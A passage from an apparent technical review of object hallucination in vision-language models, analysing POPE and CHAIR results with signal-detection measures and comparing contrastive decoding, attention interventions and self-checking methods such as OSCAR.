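Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for present objects and for absent ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means a bias toward answering "no", and a negative c means a bias toward "yes".

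*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies the same formulas to models' yes/no answers about whether two photographs show the same animal. With an unbiased threshold, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%. A model that always says "yes" makes z infinite, so the paper first adds 0.5 to each count of "yes" answers and 1 to each total. MultiModal-GPT, which said "yes" to every adversarial POPE question, would get a d′ of 0.

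A model may hallucinate because it lacks the information (low sensitivity) or because, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) puts it, its criterion is too liberal. The theory assumes that a change in bias shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models and found that it held approximately.

Yin and colleagues report neither number, but half of POPE's correct answers are "yes", so accuracy and yes-rate are enough to recover both:

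- Hit rate = accuracy + yes-rate − 50%
- False-alarm rate = yes-rate − accuracy + 50%

For greedy decoding on the random MSCOCO questions, the hit rate is 87.1 + 39.2 − 50 = 76.3%, and the false-alarm rate is 39.2 − 87.1 + 50 = 2.1%. Then z(76.3%) = 0.72 and z(2.1%) = −2.03, which gives a d′ of 2.75. With VCD the hit rate is 85.0% and the false-alarm rate 7.8%, so d′ is 1.04 + 1.42 = 2.46. In the table below, the accuracy and yes-rate come from Yin and colleagues, and the last four columns are new calculations from those two figures:

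| LLaVA-1.5 7B, random MSCOCO questions | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| Greedy, prompt to answer yes | 87.6 | 40.2 | 77.8 | 2.6 | 2.71 | 0.59 |
| Greedy, forced "yes" on close calls | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 | 2.67 | 0.35 |
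| Random sampling | 83.6 | 39.8 | 73.4 | 6.2 | 2.16 | 0.46 |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 85.4 | 39.8 | 75.2 | 4.4 | 2.39 | 0.51 |
| Sampling with VCD and the cut-off | 87.8 | 46.4 | 84.2 | 8.6 | 2.37 | 0.18 |

VCD improved accuracy while making the model worse at separating present from absent objects. On 1,500 questions about absent objects, false "yes" answers rose from about 32 to 117. Accuracy still rose because the model also correctly answered "yes" for about 130 more of the 1,500 present objects. It is strange to count this as progress on a hallucination test, since the false "yes" is the failure of interest.

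The sampled rows show the two effects separately. The cut-off alone raised sensitivity from 2.16 to 2.39. Adding the contrast with the noisy image left sensitivity unchanged but lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.18, and this shift accounts for the remaining 2.4-point gain in accuracy.

Some of the fall in d′ from 2.75 to 2.46 may come from the formula, which assumes that the evidence is equally spread for present and absent objects. The forced "yes" only moves the threshold, so its d′ should stay at 2.75, but it comes out at 2.67. Still, the forced "yes" gave nearly as many correct "yes" answers as VCD with 3.2 points fewer false alarms, and this comparison needs no assumption about spread. With VCD, d′ also falls from 2.40 to 2.18 on the popular questions and from 2.05 to 1.84 on the adversarial ones. For Qwen-VL on the random questions, the change is negligible, from 2.71 to 2.68.

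On GQA-Adversarial, VCD raised the hit rate from 84.9% to 91.3% and the false-alarm rate from 23.1% to 35.3%. Sensitivity barely changed, from 1.77 to 1.74, while the criterion moved from −0.15 to −0.49. The model was already biased toward answering "yes" and became more so, and its accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

*HallusionBench* (2023) tests for bias by comparing how often a model answers "yes" with how often "yes" is correct. This reveals a habit of favouring one answer but doesn't show how accurate the model would be without it. Similar checks apply to other closed questions, where steering may shift answers towards a particular letter or towards "agree".

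### A constant does better

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea more directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. On all 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE, they replaced the contrast with a constant added to the "Yes" side. Because the constant doesn't depend on the image, it can only move the threshold for answering "Yes". The best constant raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%. SID reached 85.9%, and VCD and ICD both fell to 85.0%.

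They picked the best constant on the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score, though tuning one number on 9,000 questions can't add much. Their other comparison avoids this problem by replacing each method's adjustments with that method's average adjustment. This raised accuracy for VCD (from 85.0% to 86.5%) and SID (from 85.9% to 86.4%), so the part of these two methods' adjustments that varied from image to image was reducing accuracy. For ICD, the replacement lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

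However, the adjustments did distinguish wrong answers from correct ones to some degree. Bendre and colleagues checked whether each method pushed the model's wrong "yes" answers further from "yes" than its correct ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. VCD scored 0.52, ICD 0.64 and SID 0.69. SID pushed both groups towards "yes", but pushed the correct answers about twice as strongly. A fairer comparison would also tune a constant for SID's scores, then test which of the two tuned versions is more accurate.

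### The same methods on written descriptions

Yin and colleagues strengthened their argument by scoring free text as well as POPE, although Bendre and colleagues describe the earlier critique as limited to tests like POPE. With greedy decoding, VCD worsened the per-caption CHAIR score from 21.6 to 25.4, and SID worsened it to 24.9. Scores also fell slightly on NoCaps, a captioning test, and on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images. With random sampling, the cut-off alone improved CHAIR from 23.2 to 22.4, while VCD, which includes the cut-off, worsened it to 25.8.

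Bendre and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models. These are CHAIR scores per caption on 500 MSCOCO images:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best throughout, and the cut-off alone beat VCD on every model. Replacing VCD's adjustments on LLaVA with random noise of similar size gave 51.4, also better than VCD. Noise can't make a description more faithful, so its two-point advantage over the cut-off alone is probably variation between runs. SID's 51.8 could be due to the same variation.

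The push towards "yes" raises POPE scores but has no counterpart in a description, so that gain doesn't transfer to free-form tests. Choosing tokens less randomly improves results on both kinds of test, even though the model uses the image no better. A method that beats random sampling on both POPE and CHAIR may therefore have only made token choice less random. Comparing it with a greedy baseline would show whether that is the case.

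### Where the "yes" account doesn't fit

These methods don't always push a model towards "yes". MiniGPT-4, an older model, answers "yes" to most questions. In results from *HALC* (2024), VCD cut its recall on random questions from 98% to 76%, and the precision figures imply that its yes-rate fell from 87% to about 66%. Accuracy hardly changed. ICD didn't raise LLaVA's yes-rate either, which went from 41.3% to 40.0% in Bendre and colleagues' test.

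InstructBLIP's gains are harder for the critics to explain. Leng and colleagues found that VCD left its recall on random MSCOCO questions almost unchanged, at 79%, while precision rose from 81.7% to 88.6%, which means false alarms fell from about 18% to 10%. Wang and colleagues report an even larger improvement for ICD on the same questions, with precision at 92.0%. A shift towards "yes" can't reduce false alarms. The cut-off might explain the gains, because both papers start from the same sampled baseline, but Yin and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, so we don't know how much it contributes for InstructBLIP.

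### Defences of contrastive decoding

One reply to this view is to distort the image differently. Xia and colleagues accept that an effective distorted input has to bring out hallucinations, and argue that SDCD's shuffled patches do so where noise may not. When they asked about objects in 1,000 images, shuffling sharply lowered the score of "Yes" for present objects and raised it for absent ones, where it ended up higher on average than the score of "No". Subtracting those scores should push answers towards "yes" for present objects and "no" for absent ones, which would be a real gain in sensitivity. This is the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found for noise, so the noise result doesn't apply to every contrastive method.

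Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, offer a more general defence. They accept that POPE can reward a yes-bias and that the cut-off distorts comparisons, so they designed a test without either. Each of its 2,000 main questions shows an image and lists five objects, only one of which is in it, and the model picks a letter. There is no "yes" to favour, and each question appears with the options in five different orders so that a preference for one letter has little effect. For each option, they subtract the model's score on the distorted input from its score on the true input, then check whether the difference is larger for the object that is present than for the four that are absent.

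This relative comparison is the right one in principle, because raising an absent object's score does no harm if the real object's score rises more. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, VCD favoured the real object on only 41.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. ICD favoured it on 93.6% and reached 77.5% accuracy, while SID favoured it on 74.7% and reached 81.5%. The best method was AvisC, which builds its distorted input from the parts of the image that attract unusually high attention and blanks out the rest. It favoured the real object on 98.3% of questions and reached 83.1% accuracy.

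This supports the critics on VCD and defends the other three methods, but the baseline again samples its answers. If a distorted input were so uninformative that all five options got the same score, the contrast with α at 1 would double every gap between the scores from the undistorted input. The ranking of the options wouldn't change, but sampling would pick the top one more often. The adjustment would also count as favouring the real object wherever the model had already ranked it first. A method that only makes answers less random could therefore score high on this test, and a greedy baseline would be needed to rule out that explanation.

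### Gains that are not bias and still don't transfer

AvisC also did well on POPE. Chen and colleagues pooled the 9,000 MSCOCO questions and found that it raised LLaVA-1.5's hit rate from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 8.1% to 7.0%. That takes d′ from 2.05 to 2.18. No change in the habit of saying "yes" can improve both rates at once. (Greedy decoding of the same model did better still in Bendre and colleagues' test, with 76.7% and 5.7%, so sampling noise may account for the gain.)

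But AvisC's written descriptions didn't improve as its POPE result would suggest. On AMBER, 46.4% of the baseline's responses contained a hallucination, against 48.0% of AvisC's, a difference small enough to treat as no change. Answer bias can't explain this, because the POPE gain didn't come from it. The cut-off can't explain it either, because it makes decoding less random, which usually helps descriptions too. ICD's POPE accuracy was slightly below the baseline's, at 82.9% against 83.1%, yet its AMBER hallucination rate was lower, at 40.2% against 46.4%.

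Answer habits also don't fully explain the results of Kaul and colleagues' training on object lists, which made descriptions much more accurate while yes/no scores fell slightly. A change in how readily the model says "yes" could explain the lower scores but not the better descriptions.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the text the model had already written caused AvisC's result. They used ordinary decoding to finish descriptions that different methods had begun. When ordinary decoding had also written the opening, the hallucination rate in the continuation was 21.3%. It rose to about 22.5% after openings by VCD, ICD or SID, and to 23.3% after openings by AvisC. A method can thus improve the choice between given objects and still produce text after which the model is more likely to invent an object.

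## The view that answering a question and writing a description are different tasks

AvisC made LLaVA-1.5 better at telling whether an object named in a question was present, but the model's descriptions didn't improve. These results contradict each other only if both tests measure the same ability, and they may not. Perhaps both scores are accurate, and a model can be good at checking for a named object but bad at writing a paragraph without inventing objects.

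A yes/no question names the object to check for. When writing a description, the model has to choose what to mention, builds on its own earlier words, and has many chances to make a mistake, but these differences are not faults in either test.

### What the question supplies

A vision-language model typically converts the image into a series of tokens and places them before the prompt. Attention lets each token draw information from the tokens before it, and every layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel. In "Is there a chair in the image?", the word "chair" comes after the image tokens, so the model can gather information about chairs from the image while it processes the question.

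Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, tested how much this matters. They blocked attention from LLaVA-1.5's output tokens to the image but left the prompt's attention to the image intact:

| Output tokens' attention to the image | POPE accuracy, random | POPE accuracy, popular | POPE accuracy, adversarial | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
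| Normal | 85.1 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 52.2 | 14.6 |
| Blocked | 83.2 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 62.4 | 32.4 |

Yes/no accuracy fell by less than two points, while the invented share of objects in descriptions more than doubled. This is the best single piece of evidence that the tasks differ, because it comes from changing the model rather than from a correlation. It suggests that the words of the question had already collected most of what the model needed to answer. (A model computes its first output token at the last position of the prompt. If the block didn't cover that position, the experiment would tell us little about yes/no answers, but the small drop in accuracy suggests that it did.)

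Even with the block, about two thirds of the objects mentioned in the descriptions were in the picture. The prompt's tokens probably pass on general information about the scene, which makes some objects easy to guess.

Naming an object can also cause errors. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that overstate the number of objects in an image, such as a request to describe four waterlilies when the image shows three. Models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but increasingly followed the prompt as the count rose. Switching off a small set of attention heads cut these errors by at least 40%. A closed question can therefore introduce a suggestion that a neutral request for a description doesn't contain, so it is not just an easier version of the open task.

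### Attention during the two kinds of error

Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Modality Bias in LVLMs*, tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat on MSCOCO images, adding up the attention from each wrong token to the prompt text and to the image. When the models answered yes/no questions wrongly, attention went mainly to the text. When they described images and named objects that weren't there, it went mainly to the image, which is surprising if hallucination comes from neglecting the image. Attention was more evenly split for correct tokens.

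They concluded that the two errors need opposite remedies, with more attention to the image for questions and more attention to the text for descriptions. Their results on descriptions don't fit this conclusion well. Boosting attention to the text alone cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score per caption from 47.6 to 35.8, but boosting attention to the image alone cut it almost as much, to 36.8. On MiniGPT-4, the image boost worked better, cutting the score from 29.6 to 22.4, compared with 25.0 for the text boost. If descriptions went wrong because the model paid too little attention to the prompt, extra attention to the image shouldn't help this much. Low attention to the prompt may also just be normal when writing a description, since "Please help me describe the image in detail" contains little information the model needs.

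Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*. They used the same 500 MSCOCO images for both tasks, with 9,000 POPE questions in total and one caption per image, and compared errors with correct tokens within each task. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, the link between image attention and error changed direction between questions and captions. But even within one model on one task, some heads attended more to the image during errors and others attended less. The two tasks do look different inside the model, but neither "too much text" nor "too much image" describes the difference.

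Research on descriptions alone is just as mixed. *AdaIAT* (2026) reports that real objects typically get 1 to 1.5 times as much image attention as invented ones. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports similar amounts for both, and attributes the error to a mismatch between the word and what the attended image region shows. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found less image attention before invented objects than before real ones in a model's early layers, but more in its middle and later layers. The amount of attention alone is not a safe basis for an explanation. Qian and colleagues' blocking experiment is stronger evidence than any of these measurements.

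### A description builds on its own words

The idea that a model's early mistakes lead to later ones predates this work on images. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions that take several steps to solve: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. After a wrong answer, they always justified it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. But when asked about such claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false.

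Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The model commits to an answer, the answer becomes part of its input, and a consistent continuation requires false support. When they told the models to think step by step first, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Here, then, the one-token answer was the weak point, and writing first helped. For hard reasoning questions, a closed answer can be worse than free text. (Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so these accuracies don't separate ability from answer bias.)

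For images, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself causes errors. In descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images by LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, invented objects tended to come late. The researchers then changed what the models had left to describe:

- They cropped 50 images to roughly the central third, which left fewer objects to recognise.
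- They put two true sentences about the image in the prompt and asked for other details.

Both changes made invented objects appear earlier. In a further test, they kept the prompt at four sentences but varied how many described the image. The more sentences described it, the earlier invented objects appeared. They attribute this to the model running out of objects it can recognise and continuing with plausible guesses because a detailed description is expected.

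These guesses are systematic. When the researchers used five different prompts for each image, about 70% of the invented mentions were of objects that appeared in more than one of the five descriptions. Invented objects in the same description also had more similar attention patterns than real ones did, as if the model were drawing on the same vague regions of the image each time.

A model's reliance on its own text isn't harmful in itself. *AdaIAT* reports that a model attends more to the text it has already written when it names a real object than when it names one that isn't there, and the paper's method reduces errors by increasing that attention. The effect probably depends on whether the earlier text helps the model find the next real object or only makes a guess sound natural.

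Hu, Lu and colleagues found that as Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B approached the word for an invented object, their attention became more diffuse and shifted away from the prompt and the earlier text. They trained a small detector on these patterns and used it to switch on contrastive decoding only when an error seemed likely, which was about 70% of the time. On 100 images, averaged over five contrastive methods, the CHAIR score per caption was 36.4 with contrast at every step and 32.4 with the detector. Switching contrast on at random 70% of the time gave 36.9, so the benefit came from choosing when to apply it, a choice that doesn't exist within a one-token answer.

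Two things weaken the result. First, the researchers left out of the detector's training data every correct object that came after the first invented one in a description. The examples of errors therefore came later in the text on average than the examples of correct objects, so the detector may have learned position as well as risk. Second, in the main test on Qwen3-VL, plain beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable, scored 30.8 without any contrast. The five methods that used the detector scored between 29.0 and 31.8, a range that includes the beam search score.

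### How errors add up

At an error rate of 2% per object, a description that mentions 20 objects has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰).

This alone can make the same improvement look very different on the two tests. If an intervention cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, accuracy on closed questions rises from 98% to 99%, which is easy to dismiss as noise, while the share of descriptions with an error falls from 33% to 18%.

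The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't, because some images are harder than others. If all the errors fell in a quarter of the images, where the rate was 8%, the average would still be 2%, but only about 20% of descriptions would contain an error. Snowballing can't change the chance of a first error, so the 33% stays the same, but it adds errors to descriptions that already contain one. It should therefore raise CHAIR per object more than CHAIR per caption.

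The error rate also rises with length. In Geigle and colleagues' test, the share of mentioned objects that were invented was about twice as high in long descriptions as in short captions. If the error rate were constant, longer texts would contain more invented objects but not a larger share of them. So accumulation explains only part of the gap between short and long answers, and objects mentioned later must be more likely to be invented.

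*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this dependence in text-only models by checking individual claims in long answers. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported, and the factor rose with model size. In the 8-billion model, about 29% of claims after a supported one were unsupported, so the rate after an unsupported one was about 50%. The effect remained in answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so hard topics are less likely to explain all of it. The same factor would matter much less in a model with a 2% error rate, raising the risk for the next object only to about 3.4%.

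Errors also became more common over the course of an answer. On one set of questions, Chakrabarti's estimates imply a rise from 11% to 28% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and from 63% to 72% for the smallest Qwen3. The bigger model made far fewer errors at both the start and the end, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is true only of the relative increase.

An experiment by Chakrabarti suggests that the words a model chooses after an unsupported claim help cause follow-up errors. Using a stronger model's probabilities to adjust the word choices between that claim and the next prevented 21–60% of these errors. The adjustment kept the average gap between the two models' predictions fixed, but it may still have passed on some of the stronger model's knowledge.

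### Shared or separate components

If judging and writing are different tasks, a model may use different parts of its network for each. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example, from arithmetic. It studied how four small language models judge whether a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 16", is valid. The models relied on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether the numbers in the solution match each other. They did most of the addition afterwards, in higher layers. When the researchers fed information from the higher layers back into the lower ones, the models became much better at spotting errors. A model could produce the right sum and still approve a wrong one, which is the reverse of the fruit-stall case. The problems involved only single-digit addition, so larger models and harder tasks may work differently.

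Qian and colleagues ranked the attention heads of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, by how strongly each favoured correct answers over wrong ones. The rankings from POPE's adversarial and random yes/no questions had a correlation of 0.82, and the rankings from adversarial questions on MSCOCO and GQA images had a correlation of 0.84. When they turned similar questions about the same images into multiple choice, the correlation fell to 0.12.

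This fits poorly with a simple division between judging and writing, because yes/no and multiple-choice questions both require a judgement. The heads seem to be specific to the answer format. Part of the drop may also come from the method, which measures how much a head directly raises the probability of the answer token. A head that raises the probability of "Yes" won't necessarily raise that of "B", even if both answers depend on the same information about the image.

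Their other comparison is more relevant to the question. They named some objects in the prompt, asked for a caption about others, and looked for the heads that read the image at the words for each set of objects. The heads that did this for objects in the prompt were largely unrelated to those that did it for objects in the model's own text, so an intervention on one group could easily miss the other.

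Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, searched for the parts behind wrong "yes" answers in five models. They used activation patching, which works like this:

1. Run the model on the normal image and save its activations.
2. Run it again with heavy noise added to the image tokens, which reduces its answers to chance.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one component's saved activations put back, and measure how far the correct answer recovers.

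On 1,000 adversarial POPE questions per model, some components had a larger effect when the model answered correctly, and others when it hallucinated. Weakening the second group cut false "yes" answers on new adversarial questions by 40–76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Weakening randomly chosen components didn't help.

The edit carried over unevenly even among closed questions. On AMBER, it reduced errors about relations between objects by 36–47% in three of the five models, but it clearly helped with attributes such as colour in only two. Its effect may also be partly due to answer bias. If false "yes" answers fell sharply and accuracy didn't rise, the models must have missed more objects that were present, as they would if they had shifted towards answering "no". Separate hit rates and false-alarm rates would show whether this happened. Only a test on written descriptions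 could show whether the same components matter for that task.

### What the view predicts

The view that these are different tasks could explain any disagreement after the fact, so it needs to make predictions. For example, it predicts that an edit to the answer token alone won't carry over to descriptions, while an edit to how the model processes the image will.

Wang, Jin and colleagues edited only the answer token. They trained a detector on attention patterns and reversed the model's "yes" or "no" whenever the detector flagged an error. Averaged over four models, this raised F1 by 2.8 points on POPE and 7.0 on AMBER's yes/no questions. They point out that the method only works for yes/no answers, because a wrong word in a description, such as "oranges", has no single opposite to replace it with. The constant that Bendre and colleagues added to "Yes" has the same limit. The prediction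 is therefore correct almost by definition for edits to the answer token.

Qian and colleagues' block changed how the model read the image, and it harmed descriptions far more than answers. An edit to image reading should therefore transfer only if it affects a route that both tasks use. Their method selects heads separately for closed and open formats, and they report improvements on both. This fits the view that the tasks are different, but it doesn't show transfer, because the edit changes with the test.

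The evidence for transfer from other attention edits is mixed:

- Zheng and Zhang's full method, which boosts attention to both text and image and adds a contrastive step, cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score per caption from 47.6 to 22.4. They report gains on adversarial POPE questions too. For LLaVA-1.5 they used nearly the same settings on both tests, so this is a reasonable case of transfer. For MiniGPT-4, the text boost was eight times as strong for descriptions as for questions.
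- Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, edited 32 heads, chosen partly because their image attention dropped around invented objects. CHAIR per caption fell from 37.0 to 23.0, and per object from 15.6 to 9.6. The model also mentioned fewer real objects, with recall down from 78% to 70%. These figures imply that invented mentions fell by about half and real ones by about a tenth, so the model wasn't simply saying less. A yes/no score for the same edited model would test the prediction.
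- Zheng, Qian and colleagues' method finds likely inventions in advance and suppresses them. It cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score per caption from 52.2 to 41.6 with almost no loss of recall. They also report better POPE scores, but on an adapted version that, like Offline POPE, scores descriptions.

Kaul and colleagues' training on object lists is a harder case for the prediction because it improved LLaVA-1.5's descriptions but not its direct yes/no answers. If the model had become better at reading images, both should have improved. The training may have mainly changed which objects the model mentioned.

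When the trained model wrote out its list first, the further gain was larger for descriptions than for yes/no answers. The list makes describing an image more like answering a series of questions about named objects, so descriptions should gain more if their main difficulty is choosing what to mention.

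## The view that the model knows more than it says

A model that struggles to choose what to mention may still be able to check its own description. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall that had none. When asked whether there was a clock in the image, the same model correctly answered no.

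On this view, the yes/no question better measures what the model has perceived in the image. The model loses some of that information when it writes, perhaps because a clock is a natural thing to mention when describing a room. If so, a gap between the two scores is good news, because developers would only need to get the model to use its perception when writing, not improve the perception itself.

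### Asking a model about its own inventions

To measure the gap, Chen, Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 7B describe 500 MSCOCO images. They then asked it a yes/no question about each object that CHAIR marked as invented, and deleted the object from the description if the answer was no. CHAIR per caption fell from 49.0 to 36.0, and CHAIR per object from 14.3 to 9.3.

These figures imply that the model rejected a little under 40% of its inventions and confirmed the rest. The researchers also asked only about invented objects, with no real ones as a control, so a model that answered no to 40% of questions at random would have produced the same improvement.

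Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VOPE*, asked eight models about all the objects in their own text, including the real ones. They designed the test for tasks such as story writing, where an absent object isn't a mistake as long as the model can tell that it is absent, but they also ran it on ordinary captions. They published the error rate among the objects each model confirmed and among those it rejected. The rejection rates below are new calculations from those figures, for six of the models:

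| Model | Invented objects rejected | Real objects rejected | Invented share of objects, before → after deleting rejected ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37% | 4% | 29.3 → 21.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 17% | 1% | 16.4 → 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 29% | 1% | 15.8 → 11.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 44% | 6% | 18.3 → 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 58% | 8% | 14.8 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 57% | 7% | 17.7 → 9.0 |

Every model rejected invented objects far more often than real ones, so a general tendency to say no can't explain the result. For Qwen2.5-VL, deleting the rejected objects would halve the share of inventions. This is the best evidence for the view from tests on images. But even the best model confirmed about four in ten of its inventions. And because real objects greatly outnumber invented ones, 44% of the objects that Qwen2.5-VL rejected were actually in the picture.

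Self-checking may also add less after another intervention has already reduced the number of invented objects. Long and colleagues tested VTI, a method that steers a model's activations, on LLaVA-1.5. By the same calculation, VTI cut the share of invented objects in captions from 24% to 11%, but the model then rejected only 17% of the remaining inventions, down from 25%.

### Right answers that a model never writes

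The evidence from text-only models goes further. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks answers. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and count the share of pairs in which the correct one gets the higher score. They compared three main sources for the score:

- the probability that the model writes the answer
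- the probability that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct
- the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 as its written answer. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, so there were eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three of the eight pairs by writing probability, in five by "True" probability, and in all eight by the probe's score.

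Gekhman and colleagues found the same order in a wider test, using about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact and three models with 7–9 billion parameters. Asking the model worked better than using its writing probability in every combination of model and kind of fact, and the probe worked better than both. The probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the model's outputs, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts.

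The probe learned from labelled examples, so its success shows that the activations contain the information but doesn't show that the model can report it. The probe probably hadn't merely learned to favour the answers the model was likely to produce, because that would have pushed an answer the model never wrote to the bottom of the ranking.

Still, little of this knowledge was easy to recover. When the researchers used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 written answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but the probe couldn't pick an answer that the model never wrote.

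In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how such gaps arise. They taught eight open models made-up facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, using only plain statements. The models generally learned to judge answers about a fact before they could write the answer themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to write the answer collapsed, while their ability to judge it declined more slowly.

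The pattern was similar for real facts. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. The average of those two, 84%, overstates the gap because random guessing would get 50%. If the model recognised some scores and guessed on the rest, 84% would mean it recognised about 68%, making the gap 18 points rather than 34.

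### Generator-validator consistency

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues were already trying to close this gap in 2023. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, they noted that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They called agreement between a model's answer and its later verdict on that answer *generator-validator consistency*.

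A model that approved everything would be perfectly consistent, so each task includes one of two safeguards. In the first, the model writes one correct and one deliberately incorrect answer, and its verdicts must match those intentions. In the second, the model sees two options in random order and must pick the one that fits what it wrote. Random guessing would score about 50% with either safeguard.

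The six tasks were arithmetic, changing one number in an equation to reach a target, trivia, rewriting text in a given style, replying harmlessly to harmful questions, and staying in a persona when the task conflicts with it. GPT-4 was consistent 95% of the time on trivia and 94% on style, but 62% on equations and 52% on personas. It averaged 75.8%, compared with 79.1% for GPT-3.5 and 59.9% for Alpaca-30B, an open model.

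They then trained Alpaca on its own answers and verdicts, keeping only the pairs that agreed, and repeated the process with the improved model. No one told it which answers were correct. Averaged over the six tasks, the results were:

| Alpaca-30B | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 65.1 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Quality of written answers | 63.9 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
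| Accuracy of verdicts | 79.9 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 |

The starting consistency is above 59.9 mainly because the model now reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs, without the filter, didn't improve consistency, so the agreement carried useful information. Most of the improvement in written answers came from the persona task, where the score rose from 42% to 84%. Written answers on trivia and style hardly changed.

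On the equation task, consistency rose from 82% after the first round to 97% after the third, while the share of correct written answers fell from 63% to 48%. Unless the two scores come from very different problems, the model must have been approving most of its own wrong answers. A smaller model, Alpaca-7B, became much more consistent about style (61% to 82%), but its rewriting got slightly worse.

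### Turning verdicts into training data

Chen, Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to images in a method they call OSCAR. It works like this:

1. The model writes a description one sentence at a time, trying several candidates for each next sentence.
2. For each candidate, the same model answers whether the sentence mentions objects that aren't in the image. The probability of "No" is the sentence's first reward.
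3. The model finishes the description from that point. If the finished text names an object that MSCOCO's labels don't list for the image, the second reward is zero. Otherwise, the model rates the text's logic, fluency and repetition from 0 to 10.
4. A search procedure passes the rewards back to earlier sentences, so a harmless-looking sentence scores badly if it tends to lead to inventions.
5. The researchers train the model to prefer the high-scoring texts over the low-scoring ones, then start again with the new model.

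After three rounds, descriptions had improved much more than answers to POPE:

| | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | POPE F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.0 → 27.6 | 14.3 → 8.2 | 85.9 → 86.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44.8 → 5.4 | 11.8 → 2.6 | 86.7 → 87.3 |

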